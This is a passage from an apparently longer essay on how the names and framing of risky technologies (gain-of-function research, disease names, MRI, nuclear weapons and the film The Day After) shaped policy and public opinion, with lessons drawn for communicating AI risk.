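The terms draw attention to different dangers. "Dual use" is about whether someone could turn useful knowledge into a weapon, "gain of function" is about what an experiment does to an organism, and "pandemic potential" is about how far the result could spread.

In 2014 the government published two different definitions of "gain of function" within a month. When it announced the funding pause in October, the U.S. Government (2014) described gain-of-function studies as research that "improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease". In a November FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) said the term covered "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". The much narrower description in the table, rather than either definition, determined which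 projects had to stop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, initially identified 18 projects that might fit that description.

*Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, issued by the White House science office (OSTP) in January 2017, advised agencies to review research on "enhanced" pathogens before funding it. The health department (HHS) adopted such a process that December and lifted the pause. According to HHS, the new reviewers considered two projects in 2018 whose gain-of-function experiments had lost funding in 2014, and found them acceptable with some changes. The projects could go ahead because a review had replaced the pause, although the new term may have sounded less alarming.

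The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace the policy.

### How "dangerous" research came to include tuberculosis

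The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), added the word "dangerous" to "gain-of-function research" but in some ways broadened what the term covered. Six of the order's seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment or altering which species it infects, closely resemble outcomes from the less strictly regulated category of the 2024 policy. That category had applied only to listed organisms, but the order had no list.

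This change affected research on tuberculosis, whose bacterium the 2024 policy had explicitly left out of the less strictly regulated category. After the 2025 order, the government paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics of the pause point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. A strain that resisted treatment could still kill many people, so there is some reason to include such research. But someone who heard that the government had stopped "dangerous gain-of-function research" would probably imagine something more like the bird flu experiments.

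The order's definition also left room for argument. Its first sentence covered research that enhances a pathogen's ability to cause disease or spread, while its list of outcomes also included helping a pathogen evade detection, which need not do either. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published more than ten months after the order's deadline, dropped that first sentence. It also extended the definition in three ways:

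- An experiment now counts if it has "a substantial risk" of producing one of the outcomes, even if the scientist doesn't seek that outcome.
- Making animals or plants more susceptible to a pathogen counts, as well as making humans more susceptible.
- Creating "mirror organisms", built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, counts as enhancing a pathogen's harmful consequences.

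To count as dangerous, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include trade losses from damage to an important farm product. Research on a crop disease that cannot infect humans might therefore qualify. The policy creates a category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can fund if an independent panel finds that it does not meet the full definition.

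Scientists have a strong incentive to stay well away from such a boundary, because those who fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage infectious disease research in general, 虎嗅网 reports. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, fears that the policy could be too loose or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports similar worries about vagueness among other supporters of tighter rules. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the breadth of the categories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

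The detailed rules were due by mid-November 2026. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still told researchers to watch for guidance and said that the projects NIH had flagged remained paused.

### From technical term to accusation

The political fight over the term has centred on a project that the American group EcoHealth Alliance ran with NIH money at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. These proteins help a virus attach to cells, and the modified viruses could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people argued that the 2014 pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither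 the pause nor the 2017 rules applied.

In Senate hearings in 2021, the Republican senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. They disagreed partly about what the term meant. A virus with a new spike protein could easily count as having "new or enhanced activity", the government's broad definition from November 2014, but it did not qualify under NIH's reading of the narrower funding rule. Viewers who knew only that the term meant something sinister could reasonably have taken the denial as a lie or as a claim that nothing risky had happened.

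An agreed definition of "gain-of-function" research would not have answered the main questions in the dispute, which were whether the experiments were safe and whether a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The definition used in a rule can exclude reckless experiments and include safe ones. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory accident had probably caused the pandemic, while the minority considered both a natural origin and an accident plausible.

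The May 2025 executive order made the accusation part of official policy. It opens by blaming the Biden administration for allowing "dangerous gain-of-function research" with too little oversight, but does not define the term until its eighth section. The definition was also new, so the order criticised the Biden administration in terms the administration had never used for its own rules.

Terms for AI could cause similar disputes. "AI safety" already means preventing catastrophe to some people and censorship to others, and a bill to ban "superintelligence" would need a legal definition of a word that most people know only from warnings. According to the Congressional Research Service, a broad ban on gain-of-function research would catch harmless work, while a narrow one might achieve little or let scientists avoid it by redefining their work. Similarly, if a law defined superintelligence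 as a system that outperforms humans at every intellectual task, a company whose system failed at one minor task could truthfully deny having built one. Its critics would consider that denial evasive, as Paul's supporters did Fauci's.

Advocates could reduce this danger by describing the conduct they oppose, such as releasing a system that failed a test of whether it helps people make weapons. People would still disagree about whether the test was fair, but they would know what the accusation was. The American history also shows why it is worth checking whether the rules change when an official name does. Much of the work continued when Britain renamed its AI institute, but in the United States the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" came with a suspension of funding.

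None of this measures how voters react to the words. The Congressional Research Service warns that the many terms for this research may confuse the public, but that is a prediction. An experiment could test the effect of the name alone by describing the same flu study as "gain-of-function research" to half of its participants and as "research on enhanced pathogens" to the rest.

### Why the WHO changed how diseases get their names

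In May 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against naming new human diseases after places ("Middle East respiratory syndrome"), people ("Chagas disease"), animals or foods ("swine flu") and occupations ("legionnaires' disease"). It preferred names that describe the symptoms, who is affected, the severity or season, and the cause if known.

The WHO said its reason was that some disease names had provoked a backlash against religious or ethnic groups, created needless barriers to travel and trade, or led to the pointless slaughter of animals. During the "swine flu" pandemic of 2009, for example, Egypt ordered the killing of all its pigs, although people were catching the virus from one another. The name may well have contributed to this decision, but most of the pigs belonged to members of Egypt's Christian minority, so the government could have had other motives.

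The guidance also discouraged words that cause undue fear, such as "fatal" and "unknown". This advice does not readily apply to "doom" and "extinction", because a disease name serves a different purpose from a warning. Doctors must use the same name for mild and deadly cases, and for years after the first alarm, while an advocate who warns of extinction is describing only the worst case. Frightening words about disease also do not always put people off. Rethink Priorities found that people liked work against pandemics about as much when the description mentioned the destruction of humanity as when it did not.

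### "Chinese virus" and "COVID-19"

The WHO followed its own advice when it chose the name "COVID-19" in February 2020. The following month, President Trump began calling the virus the "Chinese virus". *Association of "#covid19" Versus "#chinesevirus" With Anti-Asian Sentiments on Twitter* (Hswen et al., 2021) examined the hashtags people used in the weeks before and after his first tweet with the phrase. About half of the hashtags that appeared with "#chinesevirus" were anti-Asian, compared with about a fifth of those with "#covid19".

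This correlation between the phrase and the prejudice is a good reason for a health official to avoid the phrase. It doesn't show that the phrase caused the prejudice, because people chose their own hashtags, and those who already disliked Asians were probably more likely to choose "#chinesevirus".

Darling-Hammond and colleagues (2020), in *After "The China Virus" Went Viral*, tracked attitudes over time to get better evidence of causation. They used an online test that measures how readily people associate being American with European faces rather than Asian ones. Among about 339,000 non-Asian participants, this bias fell steadily from 2007 until early 2020. It began to rise on 8 March, as terms like "Chinese virus" spread on Twitter and in conservative media, and the reversal was sharper among conservatives.

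The timing is consistent with an effect of the name, but deaths, school closures and constant news about an outbreak that had begun in China came in the same weeks. People might have become more prejudiced even if everyone had said "COVID-19". The sharper change among conservatives suggests that conservative media had an influence, but those outlets also differed from others in what they reported about China. Participants had also chosen to take the test, and the pandemic may have changed who did so.

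Neither study randomly assigned the name, and an experiment that did would still have to account for the phrase's political associations. Since March 2020, "Chinese virus" has suggested that the speaker agrees with Trump, as well as where the virus came from. Democrats who read it may become warmer towards Asian Americans in protest, while Republicans may take it as a cue to blame China. The average effect could then be close to zero even though the name affected both groups.

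The name could also affect views on some policies and not others. If it makes the virus seem foreign, it could increase support for closing the border without making people more willing to wear a mask.

In November 2022 the WHO renamed an existing disease, recommending "mpox" in place of "monkeypox" after reports of racist and stigmatising language during that year's outbreak. It allowed both names for a year while people adjusted. The outbreak had already passed its peak, so falling cases and fading news coverage could explain any later drop in stigma. A fair test of the new name would also measure whether people recognise it. If people at risk don't know that "mpox" is the disease they have heard about, the new name could make them less likely to get vaccinated, at least at first.

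## Nuclear weapons and nuclear technology: renamings and their effects

MRI scans use what physicists call nuclear magnetic resonance. There is little evidence for either part of the popular story that doctors dropped the word "nuclear" in the 1980s because it frightened patients, and that dropping it helped the scanner spread around the world. If both parts are true, the story is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a gentler name for AI risk.

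### How nuclear magnetic resonance became MRI

An MRI scanner uses a magnet and radio waves to make hydrogen nuclei in the body absorb and release energy. The word "nuclear" in the earlier name, nuclear magnetic resonance, was therefore accurate, but it was easy to misunderstand because the scanner involves no radioactivity. Paul Lauterbur, one of the scanner's inventors, proposed "zeugmatography" in 1973, from a Greek word for joining, but most researchers kept the familiar term.

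Joyce's *From Numbers to Pictures* (2006) gives the fullest account of the change. The scanner reached American hospitals in the early 1980s, soon after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and at the height of the campaign against the nuclear arms race. Prospective patients and people living near hospitals were wary of it, so physicians and administrators promoted the name "magnetic resonance imaging". Other countries soon adopted the name, although some European scientists complained of "American silliness".

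This account relies on historical documents and interviews with four of the scanner's developers. It does not report how many patients refused a scan or whether fewer refused under the new name. *MR vs MRI vs NMR*, an educational web page, makes the weaker claim that the word "nuclear" disappeared "at least partially" because of patients' concerns. Diagnostic Imaging's *Promoters of nuclear industry seek support at SNM for new building* (2003) says that the scanner's promoters perceived that the public disliked the word and quickly removed it. They may therefore have acted on a prediction of how patients would react, as advocates of new names for AI risk do now.

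Rivalry between doctors may also have contributed to the renaming. Radiologists, who interpret X-rays, and specialists in nuclear medicine, who give patients small amounts of radioactive material, both had a claim to the scanner. Lauterbur recalled hearing nuclear medicine specialists say that radiologists "just looked at fuzzy pictures" and would find the technique too complicated. The new name dropped "nuclear", which linked the scanner to nuclear medicine, and added "imaging", the radiologists' speciality, to the abbreviation. Joyce describes this rivalry but does not claim it caused the renaming.

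Radiologists probably didn't need the new name, "magnetic resonance imaging", to gain control of the scanners. MacIntyre (1985), in *The Relationship of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance to Nuclear Medicine*, was still using the old name when he reported that nuclear medicine departments ran very few of the scanners.

The scanner was also spreading fast before the new name had taken over. In a September 1984 study for the US Congress, *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging Technology*, Steinberg and Cohen noted that "magnetic resonance imaging" was increasingly replacing the older term. They counted 14 scanners in American hospitals and clinics in January 1983, 34 that October and 93 in August 1984. The number grew by about 10% a month in both periods, with no sign that growth accelerated as the new name caught on.

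These figures don't rule out a benefit from the new name. Hospitals, not patients, buy scanners, and they order them well in advance. They wanted a machine that could show parts of the brain and spine that other scanners showed poorly. Patients' nervousness might have mattered more later, when scans became routine. However, nuclear medicine has survived for decades under its original name, even though it does use radioactive material.

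Removing "nuclear" from the scan's name did not end the mistaken belief that MRI uses harmful radiation. *Assessing Patient Awareness and Misconceptions Regarding MRI Radiation Risks in China* cites a survey in Ghana in which 52% of participants thought that MRI could cause cancer. In *Development and psychometric evaluation of the fear of medical imaging radiation scale*, 74% of respondents believed that MRI involves radiation, compared with 26% for ultrasound. MRI does use radio waves, which are a form of radiation, but probably few respondents had those in mind. Surveys of Chinese speakers need particular care, because the everyday Chinese name for the scan still contains the word for "nuclear". In countries that dropped the word, patients may be inferring the risk from the machine, which looks like an X-ray scanner and is usually in the same department.

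Food producers face a similar problem with irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs without making the food radioactive. American rules require a statement such as "treated with radiation" on irradiated food in shops, and some producers would prefer a term like "cold pasteurised". If shoppers bought more food with that label, it might be because they were less afraid or because they didn't realise the food had been irradiated. An experiment on these labels should therefore ask shoppers what they think the label means as well as what they would buy.

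### Rival names for weapons

Supporters and opponents of a weapon often give it different names. In the late 1970s, the American government planned a nuclear warhead that would release more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. Officials called it an "enhanced radiation weapon", while newspapers and protesters called it the "neutron bomb". President Carter postponed production in 1978 after protests in Europe. The name may have helped the protesters, but they could have made their memorable argument, that the bomb would kill people and spare buildings, under either name.

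When President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles in 1983, opponents called it "Star Wars", and the government later named it the Strategic Defense Initiative. The nickname made the plan sound like fantasy, but it also recalled a popular film in which the heroes win. To show which association was stronger, a poll would have to give everyone the same description and randomly vary the name.

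Polls about a nuclear freeze varied the policy as well as the words. The freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time. Support was high when pollsters described a freeze that both sides would observe and could verify, and much lower when they suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or keep an advantage. A voter could consistently support the first kind of freeze and oppose the second, just as voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll could want a ban on more powerful AI only if mandatory standards were not an option.

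There is better evidence that people care what kind of weapon an army uses, apart from the damage it does. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin, in which Americans judged hypothetical military strikes. The researchers independently varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. People preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed, but the type of weapon still mattered when expected deaths and the chance of success were the same.

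A name could therefore matter if it moved a weapon from an acceptable category to a forbidden one. But the experiment compared different weapons, not two names for the same weapon, and participants may have considered consequences that the descriptions left out, such as lasting contamination or retaliation. For AI, the closest equivalent would be persuading people that a superintelligent system belongs with biological weapons rather than ordinary software. A campaign would have to argue for this, because the word "superintelligence" doesn't put a system in either category.

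### From deterrence to humanitarian consequences

For most of the Cold War, people argued about nuclear weapons mainly in terms of deterrence, the idea that a country will not attack if it expects devastating retaliation. The experts in that debate were strategists and officials, and critics had to show that disarmament would not make war more likely.

From about 2010, campaigners and sympathetic governments concentrated instead on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. This gave doctors, relief workers and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki more authority in the debate. The same approach had already helped produce treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and in 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition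 of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, so only the Netherlands voted against it.

The campaign changed the subject of the argument, but also who was speaking and where governments negotiated. The nuclear-armed states could block agreement in older forums that required consensus, but the new forum decided by majority vote. The new argument may have persuaded some governments, while others had long wanted such a treaty and now had a way to get it. The campaign produced a treaty but has done much less to remove weapons, since no nuclear-armed state has joined.

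Advocates of a treaty against superintelligent AI could try the same approach, but its success would depend more on which countries signed. A treaty against nuclear weapons may strengthen the stigma against them even if only countries without them sign it, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave the most advanced laboratories free to continue their work.

### How arguments against the treaty affected Americans

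Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested how criticism affects public support for the treaty. In August 2019, they surveyed 1,219 Americans in an experiment with five groups. One group read no message against the treaty, three read objections from the American government, and the fifth received a "group cue", which relied on other people's opposition instead of the government's arguments.

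The results below come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (Daarstad, Park and Balogh, 2023), which reproduced the analysis and added results for men and women. Each figure is the percentage-point change in support for joining the treaty.

| Message | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| The United States needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
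| Group cue | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| The treaty undermines the older Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |

About 65% of people who read no objection supported joining. Either of the two strongest objections alone would reduce support to a little under half.

Each figure for the whole sample has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the two largest effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. Daarstad and colleagues describe all four effects as statistically significant, but the last is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, slightly below the usual threshold. With statistical controls, the group cue is also slightly below that threshold.

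The three government messages had the same source, so the differences in their effects probably reflect their arguments. The objection about enforcement reduced support by about 11 points more than the one about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The experiment can't show how much naming the government added to the objections' effect, because no group read the same objections without being told who made them.

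Democrats responded most to the objection about enforcement, and Republicans to the one about security. But only about 110 Democrats and 90 Republicans received each message. The standard error for a difference between the parties' reactions is about ten points, so this pattern needs to be replicated.

The differences between men and women are also less certain than they look. Daarstad and colleagues say that men became more supportive after reading the objection about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the estimated rise of 2.9 points has a standard error of about six, so it is compatible with no effect or a moderate fall. All four effects for women are measured against the same comparison group, in which 72% of women supported the treaty. If that group was unusually supportive by chance, all four estimates are too large. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons say in their reply, *Gender Analysis and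 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that they had registered no hypotheses about gender in advance.

Herzog and colleagues report that none of the messages had much effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear weapons. Someone can want a world without nuclear weapons and still think this treaty would not achieve it. Similarly, opponents of an AI moratorium may be able to turn people against it without persuading them that AI is safe, by arguing that China would ignore it or that nobody could verify it.

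These effects are several times larger than most of those found when studies varied the name for climate change. The studies concern different issues, and most Americans had probably not heard of the treaty, which would make their opinions easier to change. Still, campaigners for an AI treaty would probably gain more from a convincing answer on verification than from a better name for the risk.

The experiment shows that support was fragile, but it does not show that the humanitarian campaign chose the wrong message, because it gave people no reply to the objections and did not compare humanitarian arguments with arguments about deterrence. People's responses may also have changed since 2019. In their reply, Herzog and colleagues wonder how people would respond to the same messages after Russia's nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine, which could make people more frightened of nuclear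 weapons or more eager to keep them.

### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about the destruction of Kansas City and its surroundings in a nuclear war. More than 80 million people watched it. The campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018), says the film had a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons. If it did, that would be a strong argument for showing people vividly how AI might kill them.

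For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random national samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the evening it aired. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found little change in views of nuclear war or armaments, and the film did not start a new movement. The one surprising change was that some Americans rallied behind President Reagan.

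One reason may be that viewers had heard the government's response as well as the film's warning before they were surveyed by telephone. Right after the film, ABC interviewed Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, who defended the government's policy.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked different questions. They interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But they felt less able to make a difference, thought they had less chance of surviving a nuclear war, and had less desire to survive one.

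These findings are compatible with those of Crossen and colleagues. A film can make people think about nuclear war, and feel worse about it, without changing which policy they prefer. The rise in intentions is harder to reconcile with the absence of a new movement, but people often don't do what they tell an interviewer they will, and those who feel powerless have less reason to try. The doom message in the 63-country climate trial similarly increased sharing but reduced effort.

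Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred in people who had not watched the film. They suggest that the controversy around it was responsible, which is plausible because newspapers and schools had discussed the broadcast for weeks. But within three days of the broadcast, new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Either event could have made people think more about nuclear war, even if they had never heard of the film. Intentions increased more among viewers, which is better evidence that the film had an effect, but viewers had chosen to watch and may have responded to the news differently from other people.

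The film also came too late to have created the public's fear. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, reports that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film was shown. Many cities and states had also put a nuclear freeze on the ballot that year. The film may have attracted a large audience partly because many people were already worried.

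*The Day After* may have influenced Reagan more than it influenced its 80 million other viewers. He saw the film before the public did, and Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. The Soviet Union also shot down a Korean airliner that autumn, and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow, so no one can tell how much the film contributed. But a president can act on dread in ways that most viewers cannot, so a vivid warning about AI might likewise have its greatest effect on the few people with the power to respond.

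### Whether AI lacks a precedent

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail to engage people, but they treat *The Day After* as an exception. They attribute its apparent success to memories of the Second World War, a kind of precedent that an AI takeover lacks. They add that schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that people who remembered the war had built the movement against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s.

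The difference is real, but personal memory can't explain much about the film's American audience. Most Americans in 1983 were too young to remember the Second World War, and almost none had been in a bombed city. They knew about Hiroshima from photographs, books and lessons. No one had experienced a war with thousands of nuclear weapons, so even people who remembered 1945 had to imagine most of what the film showed.

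It is also unclear whether *The Day After* is evidence against scepticism about extinction messages. The film increased attention and dread but did little to change opinions about policy, roughly as a sceptic would have predicted. The freeze campaign is a better counterexample, because it won mass support for a specific policy while warning of annihilation.

A more important difference may be that everyone agreed nuclear weapons existed and could destroy cities. Opponents of the freeze agreed that a nuclear war would be terrible but disagreed about how to prevent one. Many people still doubt that a superintelligent AI is possible or that it would be hostile. A film about an AI takeover would have to persuade its audience that the danger was real, while *The Day After* only had to make viewers think about a danger they already accepted.

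If this is the main obstacle, a real event could help even if nobody in the audience had experienced it. The Hugging Face incident seemed to help in Engagious' dial tests, although it was far smaller than Hiroshima and did not show that AI could end civilisation. An experiment could separate memory from evidence by giving everyone the same extinction warning. Before the warning, some people would be told about a documented AI incident, others about an equally vivid fictional one, and the rest about neither. If only the documented incident made people take the warning more seriously, then evidence would matter more than being able to picture the danger.
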